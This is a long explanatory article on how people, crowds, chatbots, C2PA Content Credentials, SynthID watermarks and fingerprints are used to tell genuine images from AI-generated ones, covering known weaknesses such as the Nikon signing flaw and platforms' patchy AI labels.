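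Chatbots may be more useful for checking a claim than for examining a picture. When Brennan Center researchers asked six chatbots written questions about election conspiracy theories, all six disputed the theories, even when questioned repeatedly. About half of the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, but the overall conclusion was right. A user worried by a picture of ballot stuffing might therefore do better to ask what evidence there is of fraud at that polling place than to upload the picture.

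Asking a chatbot to check a video against news reports can also fail. NewsGuard's testers showed ChatGPT and Gemini a fake video of an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old, and both replied that news sources supported the incident. The scene was plausible enough that real reports on similar subjects looked like confirmation. A user would have to open the reports and check whether they described this arrest.

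### Asking a crowd

A viewer can also ask other people. On the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, members work together to judge whether pictures and videos are real or AI-generated. Some posts are challenges, in which the poster already knows the answer and later sends it to the forum's moderating software. Elmas (2026) compared the community's overall opinion with the answer in 285 of these challenges in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*.

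The community was right 72.3% of the time. It correctly identified about 80% of the AI-generated items but also called 33% of the real ones AI-generated. This gives a d′ of about 1.27, higher than any group in the table of individual tests. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the material was different and the "correct" answers depended on the honesty of the people posting.

Discussion seems to help most when several people give reasons. The majority was right on 85% of the 27 posts where at least four commenters gave a reasoned verdict, but on only 45% of the 20 posts where exactly three did, often because two commenters who suspected a fake outvoted one who was correct. With so few posts, these figures are only suggestive.

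The crowd's members may be right to be suspicious of what people post to their group, because 42% of the 285 items were AI-generated. But the same suspicion would be a serious problem in a feed of mostly genuine news footage. If only 2% of items were synthetic, fewer than 5% of those the crowd called fake would be fake, hardly better than the share for student volunteers working alone.

The community also became more suspicious during the year that Elmas studied. The odds that it would misjudge a real item as AI-generated rose by about 16% a month. Its success with AI-generated items appears to have risen at a similar rate, so its overall accuracy didn't change significantly. Members seem to have become more likely to call any item AI-generated without getting better at telling real from fake. Such an audience would be increasingly likely to believe a politician who dismissed a genuine recording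 as fake.

About 70% of the comments in which members gave a reason mentioned a visible or audible detail, such as strange hands or a blurred background. Only 4% cited an outside source, such as an earlier copy of the picture, and fewer than a third of those concluded that the item was AI-generated. Tracing a picture often seems to have shown that it was genuine, so it is a useful habit for people who worry about rejecting genuine recordings.

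Source-checking may be rare partly because the forum's rules forbid members from giving away the answer to a challenge. Someone with a genuine question might get better help, because members can then link to the original. But the moderating software publishes the community's overall opinion only after 12 hours, which may be too late for a breaking story.

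## Content Credentials, a signed record of a file's origin

Content Credentials record where a picture came from, and the camera or program signs that record when it makes the picture. Without them, people have to guess the origin after the picture reaches them, using their own judgment, a detector or a chatbot.

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021 to write a common standard for these records. C2PA released the first full version in January 2022. According to its list of announcements, Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok joined in July 2026.

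### From the camera to the newspaper site

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a minister in a flooded street. Her camera follows the standard, so it attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest starts with assertions, which are separate statements about the picture. C2PA (2025), in a paper answering common questions, counts 20 standard kinds of assertion but makes only two compulsory. One describes what the device did, in this case creating the file. The other ties the manifest to the picture. A camera can add further details, and Nikon's manual mentions the camera used, the date and time, and the photographer.

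The camera ties the record to the picture by storing a hash, a short code that software computes from the picture's data. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, whereas a fingerprint stays similar when someone resizes the picture. C2PA's examples use 256-bit hashes, so the chance that an altered picture would happen to have the same hash is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or 1 in 10⁷⁷.

The camera then computes a hash of each assertion and lists these hashes in a summary called the claim, which it signs. A digital signature is a code that the signer computes from data with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. Although the camera signs only the claim, the signature protects the assertions too. If someone changes the date in an assertion, the assertion's hash will no longer match the one in the claim. If they also update the hash in the claim, the signature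 will no longer match, and they can't make a new one without the camera's secret key.

A forger could still sign a file with their own key, so the reader's software must check whose key it is. It does this using a certificate, which is a signed statement from an organisation called a certificate authority that a public key belongs to a particular company or device. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that they have reached the right site. C2PA publishes a trust list of the authorities whose certificates the software should accept.

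Certificates expire, so the camera can also have an online time-stamp authority sign the time, which shows that the record existed while the certificate was valid. If the photographer has no connection in the flooded town, somebody can add the time stamp later, as long as the certificate is still valid.

A picture editor at the newspaper crops the photograph and lightens the minister's face. The editing program checks the camera's manifest, stores the result, and starts a new manifest that records the camera's version as the parent of the edited one. The program lists the edits, computes a hash of the new picture, and signs the new manifest with its own certificate. The camera's manifest stays in the file as part of the history.

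The edited file no longer contains all of the original pixels, so the reader's software can't compare them with the camera's hash and has to rely on the check the editing program made. Apple (2026), which has built its own system for iPhones, objects that someone could compromise any step in such a chain of edits and that "a viewer has no way to detect such a failure".

Finally, the newspaper's publishing software resizes the picture for the web and adds a third manifest, which records the publication and has the newspaper's signature. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, maintains a list of verified news publishers for this purpose, according to Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media*. But a camera's or program's signature may identify only the tool, not the person using it. Perry and Scouten (2025), in *C2PA & CAWG*, explain that C2PA covers what happened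 to a file and how, while the separate Creator Assertions Working Group covers who was responsible.

### What a checker reports

A reader can now open the picture in a checker, which tests the hashes and the signature and looks for the certificate authority on the trust list.

| State of the flood picture | What the checker should report | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Record intact, signer's authority on the trust list | Valid and trusted, with the signer and history | Nobody has changed the picture since the newspaper signed it |
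| One pixel changed after signing | Invalid, because the hash doesn't match | Someone or some software has changed the file |
| Record intact, signer's authority not on the list | Valid, but from an unknown signer | The file is unchanged since signing, but anybody could have signed it |
| No record | No Content Credentials found | Nothing about whether the picture is genuine |

When the hash doesn't match, a person checking the file can't tell whether someone erased a body from the water or a website compressed the file. A careful forger would delete the manifest, leaving no record instead of a broken one, so the warning about changed pixels mainly catches accidents and careless forgers. It is more useful to a newsroom that expects signed files from its own photographer, because a broken or missing record would be a reason to call her.

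An unknown signer may be honest. For example, a genuine photograph can have a certificate from an older, interim trust list. C2PA planned to freeze that list on 1 January 2026, but pictures signed while the old certificates were valid would still count as valid under the earlier rules (Quinn, 2025, slides for IPTC).

A missing manifest proves nothing about a file's origin. The flood picture might have no manifest because AI made it, because the photographer used a ten-year-old camera or because a colleague took a screenshot. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a manifest as evidence when it is present and "silent when absent". C2PA applies the same principle when an editor combines several pictures. If one of them has no manifest, a checker logs its provenance as unknown and doesn't treat this as an error.

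A valid signature doesn't make the caption true either. If the minister had posed for two minutes and left, the picture would still pass every test with the caption "Minister helps flood victims". C2PA states that Content Credentials show only whether the provenance information is well formed, free from tampering and signed by someone on a known trust list.

### Recording the use of AI

The latest version of the standard, 2.4, dates from April 2026, according to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026). C2PA says the previous version, from January, extended the records to live video.

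C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026), a guide to version 2.4, explains how AI tools should mark their output. The tool gives a code for the content's source. One code means that a trained model made the whole picture, and another means that AI altered or enhanced an existing one.

The tool can also attach an AI disclosure, named "c2pa.ai-disclosure" in the standard. The disclosure must give the type of model. It may also give the model's name, an identifier, a scientific subject area and the degree of human oversight, for example that a person guided the model with prompts. The standard also allows the tool to store the prompt, although C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal information.

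If the picture editor had used AI to remove a lamp post from the flood scene, the program would record an AI edit and could store the coordinates of the changed area. In C2PA's example, a rectangle 415 pixels wide and 390 pixels high marks where a tree used to be. These coordinates could defeat the attack Young and colleagues described, in which a trivial AI edit makes a genuine photograph look synthetic. A website could outline where the lamp post had stood and leave the minister unmarked. But the record is valid without the coordinates, and they help readers only if the website shows them.

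### A valid signature on a fake

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera on 27 August 2025 and confirmed a flaw in the feature eight days later. The photographer Adam Horshack had found that he could make the camera sign a picture it hadn't taken. He then obtained a valid signature for an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane.

Nikon suspended the service and told customers it would invalidate all the certificates it had issued, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports. Invalidating them also removed the proof of origin from genuine photographs that customers had signed.

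However, revoking a certificate protects readers only if their software checks for revocation, and the available verification tools didn't do so by default. When Horshack made one run this check, it correctly rejected his pictures. He asked the developers of a C2PA verification tool to make the check automatic.

Months later, Golaszewski and colleagues found that Adobe's checker still showed the camera's signature on an AI image as valid. A reader who used it could have believed the fake even after Nikon revoked the faulty certificates. Another checker showed the signature as invalid, but neither indicated that the certificate had been revoked. (Golaszewski and colleagues date the revocation to November 2025, whereas PetaPixel had reported it in September.)

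C2PA made these checks optional partly to protect privacy, since looking up a certificate online can reveal to its issuer that someone is examining a file signed with it. Golaszewski and colleagues reply that checkers could reveal much less by downloading a list of all revoked certificates, but that the standard forbids this. Their argument is persuasive because readers most need a warning when a key has been stolen or misused.

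The same researchers found that an attacker could replace a record's time stamp without being detected. They also found that products approved under C2PA's conformance programme sometimes gave contradictory verdicts on the same file. Those contradictions are hard to reconcile with the claim in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026* that the programme "ensures that implementations of the standard behave consistently". C2PA requires companies to provide evidence that their products conform, but Golaszewski and colleagues object that the programme relies largely on what companies report and doesn't examine the code.

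Even an accurate record can later fail verification. A picture from a pilot project by Arizona's Secretary of State passed verification checks in January 2025 and failed them a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Golaszewski and colleagues attribute such failures partly to expired certificates. C2PA's time stamps are meant to prevent this, but the signer has to add one.

The researchers conclude that nobody should yet rely on C2PA for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. That seems right for a file whose signature is the only evidence of its origin. Their warning matters less for the flood picture on the newspaper's own site, where readers already depend on the newspaper's honesty and its editors can speak to the photographer.

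Cameras are also hard to secure because an attacker can own one and study it for as long as they like. Young and colleagues argue that ordinary cameras working offline can't provide high-confidence records, and that makers need to protect signing with secure hardware. Since version 2.3, certificates can indicate how secure the signing device is. Designers of a checker could use this to show less confidence in records from weakly protected cameras, if they found a way to explain it to readers.

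### Cameras, phones and newsrooms in late 2026

In October 2023, Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera with C2PA signing. Stout's *Sony Camera Verify now widely available* describes where the main camera makers stood on 2 December 2026. The table combines his account with announcements and reports about phones.

| Maker | Signing available | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Leica | C2PA in several cameras | Not in every model |
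| Sony | C2PA in ten camera models | Paid licence; individuals can sign only still pictures |
| Canon | C2PA in the EOS R1 and EOS R5 Mark II | For news organisations, starting in Europe, the Middle East and Africa |
| Nikon | None at present | Service suspended since September 2025 |
| Fujifilm and Panasonic | None yet | Both support the standard |
| Google | C2PA in Pixel phones, including the Pixel 10 Pro | The Pixel 10 Pro leaves location data unprotected |
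| Apple | Its own system in the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max | Photographers must turn it on |

Sony's service shows how much effort signing can still take. An individual photographer needs one of the ten cameras and a licence that costs $24.99 a year. They can then upload pictures and share a web report on how the camera took each one, but the free plan includes only one report a month after an introductory bonus. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* states that the company doesn't verify whether a photograph shows what somebody claims.

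Sony has offered signing to news organisations since 2023, first in trials and later for regular reporting and international sporting events. It extended this to video in March 2026. Canon (2026) announced its own system for news organisations in May, including software to issue certificates, add time stamps and check a picture's history. These announcements show that newsrooms can sign photographs, but not how many do so routinely or how often the records reach readers. C2PA counts more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials, but that figure isn't limited to news organisations.

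Apple's Reference Image system, announced in September 2026, works differently from the camera in the flood example. The image sensor signs the raw pixels before the phone's main software can touch them. If the photographer later wants a viewable copy, the phone sends the signed data to Apple's servers, which check it, do the minimum processing needed to make a picture, and sign the result. Apple says no one, including Apple, can see the pictures during this process.

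The phone also obtains a signed time every 15 minutes on average, and another after the photographer takes the picture. If the last signed time before the flood picture was 10.00 and the one after it was 10.06, the photographer must have taken it between those times. This is stronger evidence than the phone's own clock.

In *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026), the human rights campaigner Sam Gregory considers the feature the most reliable method so far of showing that a photograph depicts reality. Gregory worked on C2PA's study of potential harms, and Apple briefed him before the launch. Developers were more sceptical. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports their objections that somebody could photograph a screen and that the promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. iClarified's *Apple Reference Image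 Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026) notes that the feature was restricted in China and the EU at launch.

Any signing camera can sign a photo of a fake image shown on a screen, because the sensor did capture light from the screen. Sony's cameras try to detect this by recording depth, since a screen showing a flooded street is flat, unlike a real street. Stout notes that the check is sometimes inconclusive. Gregory found nothing in Apple's technical paper about whether its fraud checks cover this trick.

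### Why C2PA's supporters want signed records

Supporters of C2PA mainly want to help honest photographers and publishers prove where their work came from. Gregory and his colleagues at the human rights group WITNESS began building similar tools about 15 years ago, after people dismissed genuine footage from Syria and elsewhere as false. Signed records could help a photographer answer that accusation without having to show that she is trustworthy.

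Content Credentials have an important advantage over detectors, because a signature check doesn't depend on how convincing a fake looks. A fake video, however realistic, wouldn't have a newspaper's signature unless someone stole the newspaper's key or tricked its staff or software into signing it.

Young and colleagues add that signing can protect publishers from impersonation. The makers of the fake RTÉ bulletin copied the studio and the newsreader's voice, but they couldn't have forged an RTÉ signature. Signatures would have helped viewers on Facebook only if RTÉ had signed its real bulletins, Facebook had preserved and shown the signatures, and viewers had known to expect them.

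Critics point out that many records never reach the viewer. Darapaneni and colleagues report that screenshots, re-encoding and most methods of uploading remove them. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms routinely remove or corrupt records, and proposes storing copies in a database, where software can use a watermark or fingerprint to find them.

Old equipment poses a different problem, because a camera that never made a record has none to recover. C2PA replies that somebody else can sign the file later. A newspaper that receives a video from a bystander's old phone could investigate it and publish it under its own signature. Readers would then rely on the newspaper's investigation instead of the phone's record, much as they did before C2PA existed. This would help a witness whom a newspaper takes seriously, but not one who posts the video alone.

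Newer equipment doesn't solve this for everyone either. Sony limits video signing to news organisations. Apple's system covers photographs but not video, so a bystander who films a police shooting on the latest iPhone can't use it for the footage.

### Privacy and the photographer's safety

A signature can expose a photographer even when the record doesn't name her. Suppose a protester publishes one photograph under her own name and another anonymously. If her camera signs both with the same certificate, the police could use the named photograph to trace the anonymous one to her. Microsoft Research lists retaliation, coercion and unwanted tracking among the risks.

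C2PA's rules make signing optional and let people remove some sensitive details. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon warn that companies could override these protections in the products they build. They also point out that C2PA, in its own assessment of potential harms, accepts that people could lose control of personal information and that others could use the system to suppress speech.

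Some of these risks have technical remedies. Microsoft's researchers have released a prototype that hides the signer's identity while letting others verify the signature. Apple uses the same signature for every finished picture, so outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from the same phone. If Apple discovers a fraud, it can revoke the pictures involved without revealing who took them.

Other privacy measures can make a record easier to falsify. Google's Pixel 10 Pro keeps location data in a part of the file that the hash doesn't cover. C2PA allows this so that people can remove sensitive details without invalidating the record. Golaszewski and colleagues inserted a false location there, and an approved checker displayed it without a warning. They propose protecting these details with additional signatures, so that a photographer could remove her location but nobody could replace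 it.

### Control over the trust list

Whoever controls the trust list has considerable influence over which pictures look credible. A free camera app might produce accurate records, but if its developer's certificate came from an authority that C2PA doesn't recognise, checkers would show the signer as unknown. Kaye and Dixon write that certified authorities in this system decide whether trust signals are valid, and that simply lacking a record can count against a file.

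C2PA says any certificate authority that meets published requirements can join the list, and companies can apply to have their products approved. Some restriction is necessary, because a list open to everyone would let a forger get a certificate in a newspaper's name. Other organisations can also decide whom to recognise, at least where checkers use their lists. IPTC, for example, keeps a separate list of news publishers.

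But C2PA doesn't assess whether the people who use approved products are honest. A propaganda outlet could sign a staged photograph with an approved camera and get the same "valid" result as the newspaper's flood picture, so readers would still have to decide which to believe.

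## Watermarks, fingerprints and Microsoft's test of combining them

A screenshot does not copy a file's manifest, but it can preserve an invisible watermark because the watermark is in the pixels. However, a watermark holds far less information than a manifest, and software can only estimate whether one is present.

Google said its SynthID watermark was in more than 100 billion images and videos in May 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*) and 180 billion in October (gen-ai.news, 2026, *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks*).

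### How SynthID marks and reads a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which uses two neural networks. The encoder adds the mark by slightly changing the pixels of a finished picture, and the decoder scores how likely any given picture is to contain it. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, Google can use it with any image generator, including future ones.

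Google's engineers trained the two networks against common kinds of damage. The encoder marks a picture, the training software crops, compresses or otherwise alters it, and the decoder must distinguish it from an unmarked picture altered in the same way. The software adjusts the networks slightly after each mistake, and a separate limit stops the encoder from changing the picture's appearance too much. After many rounds, the encoder produces patterns that survive everyday handling and that the decoder can find.

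Google relied on people to judge whether the watermark was invisible, because automatic measures missed obvious flaws. Outside raters looked for flaws in 1,000 generated pictures, with and without watermarks, and gave 10,000 ratings for each watermarking system tested. SynthID added the fewest visible flaws. Logos, sparse drawings and black-and-white photographs are harder to watermark because they have little texture to hide a pattern.

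The encoder can also hide a short message, such as a code for the company whose tool made the picture. The version Google offers to partners fits a 136-bit message into a 512-by-512-pixel picture.

For over a year, only selected testers could use Google's dedicated detector. Google opened it to everyone on 7 October 2026, as Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*. Anyone who signs in can upload a picture, video or sound clip. The detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and will soon recognise Apple's, according to Simons (2026) in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*. Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software.

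People can also use Gemini, Search and Chrome to check for Google's own marks, according to Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID*. OpenAI runs a separate public checker that looks for Content Credentials and SynthID in images, audio and PDFs from its own products.

### False alarms and damaged copies

In a simplified example, a company hides the same secret sequence of 100 bits in every picture its tool makes. To check a picture for this mark, a decoder reads 100 bits from it and counts how many match the secret sequence. In an unmarked picture, each bit matches with probability one half, so about 50 will match by chance.

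If the company requires at least 75 matches, the chance of a false alarm is:

P(75 or more matches) = [C(100,75) + C(100,76) + … + C(100,100)] / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00000028

Here C(100,75) is the number of ways to choose which 75 of the 100 bits match. The result is about 3 in 10 million, or roughly 300 false alarms in a billion unmarked pictures.

A stricter rule would cause fewer false alarms but miss more marked pictures, because compression and cropping damage some of the bits. The table shows what happens if the decoder reads each bit of a damaged copy correctly 80% or 70% of the time.

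| Matches required | False alarms per billion unmarked pictures | Damaged copies caught, 80% of bits correct | Damaged copies caught, 70% of bits correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 28 million | over 99.9% | 99% |
| 65 | 1.8 million | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 70 | 39,000 | 99% | 55% |
| 75 | 280 | 91% | 16% |
| 80 | fewer than 1 | 56% | 2% |

The right threshold depends on how many pictures are being checked. A journalist with one suspicious picture might accept a threshold of 65, which gives a false alarm about once in 570 unmarked pictures. At that threshold, a platform that scans a billion unmarked pictures would wrongly flag about 1.8 million.

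A developer can avoid this trade-off only by accepting another. A stronger watermark survives more damage but is easier to see, and a shorter message is easier to recover but holds less information about the picture's origin.

Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a decoder reads usually don't behave like independent fair coin tosses, and that small departures can greatly affect the number of false alarms. If unmarked pictures matched each secret bit 55% of the time, the rule of 75 would produce about 29,000 false alarms per billion, a hundred times as many as with fair coins. Google therefore sets its threshold by running the decoder on a large set of pictures and counting the mistakes. SynthID also uses a separate score to decide whether a mark is present, and reads the hidden message only when it needs to.

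The SynthID researchers tested the partner version on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of everyday change, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures. The decoder found 99.98% of the marks after changes of random strength and 99.72% after the most severe ones. The next best system in the severe test, Meta's WAM, found 83.37%.

An older system called StegaStamp found every mark after the most severe loss of quality, but only about 15% after the most severe spatial changes, which include cropping and rotation. Calling a watermark "robust" is therefore not very informative without specifying what the mark survives.

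A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be too high for scanning a whole platform, because it would mean a million mistakes in a billion pictures. Rijo found no accuracy rates in the documentation for Google's public detector, which may use a different threshold. Google acknowledges in its guidance that the detector can, very rarely, report a watermark in a file that never had one.

None of these rates covers deliberate attacks, in which people remove watermarks from synthetic pictures or forge them on pictures that should not have them. A newsroom guide from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) mentions online tools whose makers claim they can remove SynthID. Young and colleagues cite research in which removal was nearly perfect, and they consider forgery difficult but possible.

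A picture without a watermark may therefore still be synthetic, and a watermark alone shouldn't be treated as proof that a picture is synthetic. Raising the threshold could reduce the 300 accidental false alarms per billion, but it wouldn't solve the forgery problem, because a successful forger could make a genuine photograph match all 100 bits.

### Fingerprints and near matches

A fingerprint is a short code computed from a picture without changing the picture. One simple method shrinks the picture to a grid of 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each of the rest, which gives a 64-bit code. Compressing the picture barely changes the code, so software can find a near-copy by searching a database for codes that differ in only a few places.

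Fingerprints are useful for finding copies of known pictures, and companies already use them to find illegal images and copyrighted videos. But a near match is weaker evidence than a watermark, because a fingerprint is computed from the picture's appearance. Two photographers side by side at a press conference may take pictures with almost the same fingerprint, whereas an unmarked picture would match a watermark's secret sequence only by chance.

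A near match can also hide an important edit. The White House's altered photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would probably have had a fingerprint close to the original's, because only her face changed. The match would have helped a journalist find the original, provided it was in the database. But a tool that reported only a match with a known government photograph would have made the altered version look genuine.

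False matches also become more common as the database grows. Suppose the chance that an unrelated picture matches any one stored code is one in a billion. With a million stored codes, about one search in a thousand would return a false match. With 180 billion, the number of items Google has marked, each search would return about 180 false matches. Gowal and colleagues suggest storing the codes for only a limited period, which keeps the database smaller but makes older pictures impossible to find. A watermark detector doesn't have this problem when it compares every picture with the same secret.

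The two methods can still support each other. A checker could require both the right watermark and a matching fingerprint before attributing a picture to a company's tool. A genuine photograph with a forged watermark would then fail the check, because the company would have no record of making anything like it.

### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues extended this idea in their report for Microsoft by asking what a checker could conclude if a picture started with a signed manifest, a watermark and a fingerprint. They reasoned through possible results rather than running software on a collection of files.

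In their example, an AI service in a secure data centre creates a picture and signs its manifest. It also hides a watermark containing an identifying code in the picture and computes a fingerprint. The service stores a copy of the manifest in a database and can find that copy using either the code or the fingerprint. Anyone may then edit the picture, strip its manifest or attack its watermark. A checker later receives some version of the file.

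The attached manifest can match the file, fail to match it or be missing. The watermark check has five possible results: the watermark leads to a stored manifest that matches the file, to one that doesn't match, or to no manifest; the checker finds no watermark; or the checker can't look for one. The fingerprint check has five similar results. That makes 75 combinations (3 × 5 × 5), but the report lists 60. It seems to leave out contradictory ones, such as a file that is identical to the stored original according to the watermark but has a different fingerprint.

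Twenty of these 60 reach what the researchers call high-confidence authentication, meaning the file is exactly the one the signer signed and nobody has changed the signer's statements about it.

A checker can reach high confidence in two ways. It can validate the manifest attached to the file, without needing the watermark or fingerprint, or it can find a watermark that leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file. The table counts the combinations in the report's list.

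| What the checker finds | Combinations | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A valid attached manifest that matches the file | 16 | High |
| No valid attached manifest, but a watermark that leads to a matching one | 4 | High |
| A watermark that leads to a manifest that doesn't match the file | 10 | Low |
| No manifest through the watermark, but a fingerprint match | 18 | Lowest |
| None of these | 12 | The checker can't say where the file came from |

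The 20 combinations are a third of the list, but a checker wouldn't necessarily authenticate a third of files. Young and colleagues expect most files to fall into the bottom row until signed manifests become much more common.

The watermark route may also help verify fewer pictures than it appears to. It works when someone has removed or replaced the manifest but left the picture's data unchanged. Watermarks are designed to survive everyday changes such as compression, and they often do when a platform compresses a picture. But the hash will no longer match, so the result drops to low confidence, and the watermark can only lead to the record of an earlier version.

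The checker must also read the watermark's code correctly, not just detect the watermark, because the code is needed to find the right manifest. In Google's tests, the decoder read 99.59% of the hidden bits correctly after changes of random strength. If the errors were spread evenly, it would read all 136 bits correctly in only about 57% of pictures. Developers can fix many of these errors by repeating parts of the message, but that leaves less room for information.

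Microsoft helped found C2PA, and the report's definition of high confidence requires a match with a C2PA manifest. No combination without a manifest could have qualified, so the finding that manifests are essential follows partly from the definition. The definition is still reasonable, because neither a watermark nor a fingerprint can prove that every pixel is unchanged.

The low ranking of fingerprints is harder to understand. In eight of the combinations, the fingerprint leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file exactly, yet the report rates these combinations low or lowest and calls for human review of most of them. An exact match should be equally convincing no matter how the checker found the manifest. The stronger argument against fingerprints is that they are expensive to store and produce too many false matches at scale.

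### What Microsoft would show the public

Young and colleagues recommend that companies consider showing the public only high-confidence results. Social media sites and public checking tools would normally show information from a validated manifest. A tool that also displayed weaker results would have to keep them clearly separate, because ordinary users might trust them too much. Investigators could see the weaker results, since they can weigh them against other evidence.

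Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* also recommends that checkers show which part of a picture someone edited, with a small copy of the original where possible. It favours a single standard design for visible marks that people around the world can recognise. It warns that people may trust a forged visible mark and not look at the signed record.

With this caution, the public would see no information about most pictures. The researchers accept that companies have to choose between reliable information about fewer files and less reliable information about more of them. They suggest that this choice might change if signed pictures became common and people began to distrust the rest. Checkers might then need to explain when they can't establish a file's origin.

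Google's public detector reports a watermark even when there is no manifest behind it. Microsoft's scheme puts such a watermark in the bottom row if there is also no fingerprint match. But that scheme is meant to establish whether a file is an exact copy with a reliable history, while Google's detector only tells the user whether one of a few companies' AI tools probably made or edited it.

For that narrower question, a watermark is good evidence, and the public benefits from seeing it. Journalists used SynthID to identify some of the fake pictures of Nicolás Maduro's capture before any official photograph was available. If Microsoft's advice had been followed strictly, ordinary readers might not have been able to do the same.

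Young and colleagues also worry that attackers can learn from public detectors. They recommend that companies add extra safeguards, such as using several watermarks, before opening a detector to everyone. Google's daily limits and ban on bulk checking may reduce this risk, but they also make its detector less useful to a newsroom with thousands of pictures to check.

OpenAI has combined Content Credentials with SynthID watermarks since May 2026. According to its *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), Content Credentials give more detail, while SynthID is more likely to survive a screenshot. The announcement doesn't describe a watermark that can be used to find a lost manifest. A user who checks a screenshot may therefore learn that OpenAI's tools processed the picture, but not what they changed.

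### Genuine pictures that look synthetic

A trivial AI edit to a real photograph can seem to confirm a false claim that the photograph is fake. Young and colleagues warn about this attack, and Young gives an example in Microsoft's *A new study explores how AI shapes what you can trust online*. Supporters of an away team claim that a real photograph of a crowd cheering for the home team is fake, and someone uses AI to alter one person in the corner. A checker then reports that AI was used, which seems to support the claim about the whole crowd.

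The watermark in this example would be working properly. According to Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, a positive result in Gemini means that Google's AI created or edited all or part of the file. The new public detector shows which segments of a video or sound clip have a watermark, but for a still picture it shows only whether there is one. A user couldn't tell from this result whether AI had invented the crowd or retouched a scarf.

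This can also happen when nobody intends to deceive. Young and colleagues note that some photo apps use AI to touch up pictures automatically, so the photographer may not know. If such an app also added a watermark, an honest witness could publish a real photograph that a checker would report as made or edited with AI. A politician who wanted to dismiss the photograph could then cite the checker's result, which would be accurate.

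The researchers also describe the opposite problem, in which a synthetic picture gets a signed record that presents it as a photograph, as happened with the Nikon camera. They warn about checkers that display unsigned dates and times, because anyone can change these to make an old disaster look recent.

A record showing where edits were made would solve much of the problem in the crowd example, so it is better than a watermark result alone when both are available. However, the attacks described in the report are illustrations, and the report includes no figures on how often people attempt them or how many viewers they mislead.

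### Fakes from models that add no mark

The main objection to watermarking is that people who want to deceive can use open models that add no mark. Agreements between large companies don't affect these models. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures apply only to its own products. Even if an open model's developer included a watermarking step, users who run the software themselves could skip it.

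This objection is strong because open models are no longer obviously worse. In the DF26 experiment, viewers had the most trouble with clips from one of them, LTX 2.3. A capable forger can therefore avoid watermarks and still make a convincing fake.

Supporters of watermarking reply that marking most ordinary output still narrows the problem. Many people who make misleading pictures use whatever tool is convenient, and some don't intend to deceive anyone. An X user said openly that he had used AI to make the widely shared picture of soldiers leading Maduro away, but other people then presented it as real. A watermark suits such cases because it can stay with the picture after the maker's explanation is gone.

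The Maduro pictures show that watermarks can expose influential fakes, but not how often they do. Researchers can easily recognise fakes that have watermarks, but they may never notice some of those that don't. Google's total of 180 billion includes a vast number of harmless pictures and doesn't measure the share of deceptive fakes that have a watermark.

The evidence for the objection is also incomplete, because it shows that forgers can avoid marked tools but not that most of them do. Some won't know about the watermark or won't bother to set up an open model. More forgers may avoid marked tools as public detectors make marked fakes easier to expose, so today's cases may overstate how useful watermarks will be in a few years.

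How much a "not detected" result should reassure a viewer depends on which tools forgers use. Suppose a picture is equally likely to be genuine or fake, 60% of fakes start with a mark the detector recognises, and 80% of those marks survive. The detector would then catch 48% of fakes, and a "not detected" result would lower the chance that the picture is fake from 50% to 34%. If forgers switched to open models until only 10% of fakes started with a mark, the same result would lower that chance only from 50% to 48%.

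## Whether platforms show the labels they promised

Few people will check every suspicious picture with a public detector, so most viewers depend on the platform to read a signed record or watermark and show them a label. The large platforms have promised to do this. In February 2024, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said it was important to help people know when AI had created the photorealistic content they were seeing. TikTok and LinkedIn said the same year that they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

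Outsiders can test these promises by uploading AI-generated files and checking whether a label appears. The test should be easy to pass, because the testers use well-known generators and don't try to disguise the files.

### Uploading known AI files

In autumn 2025, Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content. Over three weeks it published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, about 33%. Pinterest labelled the highest share, 55%. Google and Meta regularly failed to label material made with their own generators, and TikTok labelled only material made with its in-app tool.

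Meta, Pinterest and TikTok declined to comment on the record, but didn't dispute the results and said labelling was a work in progress. Google and LinkedIn didn't reply.

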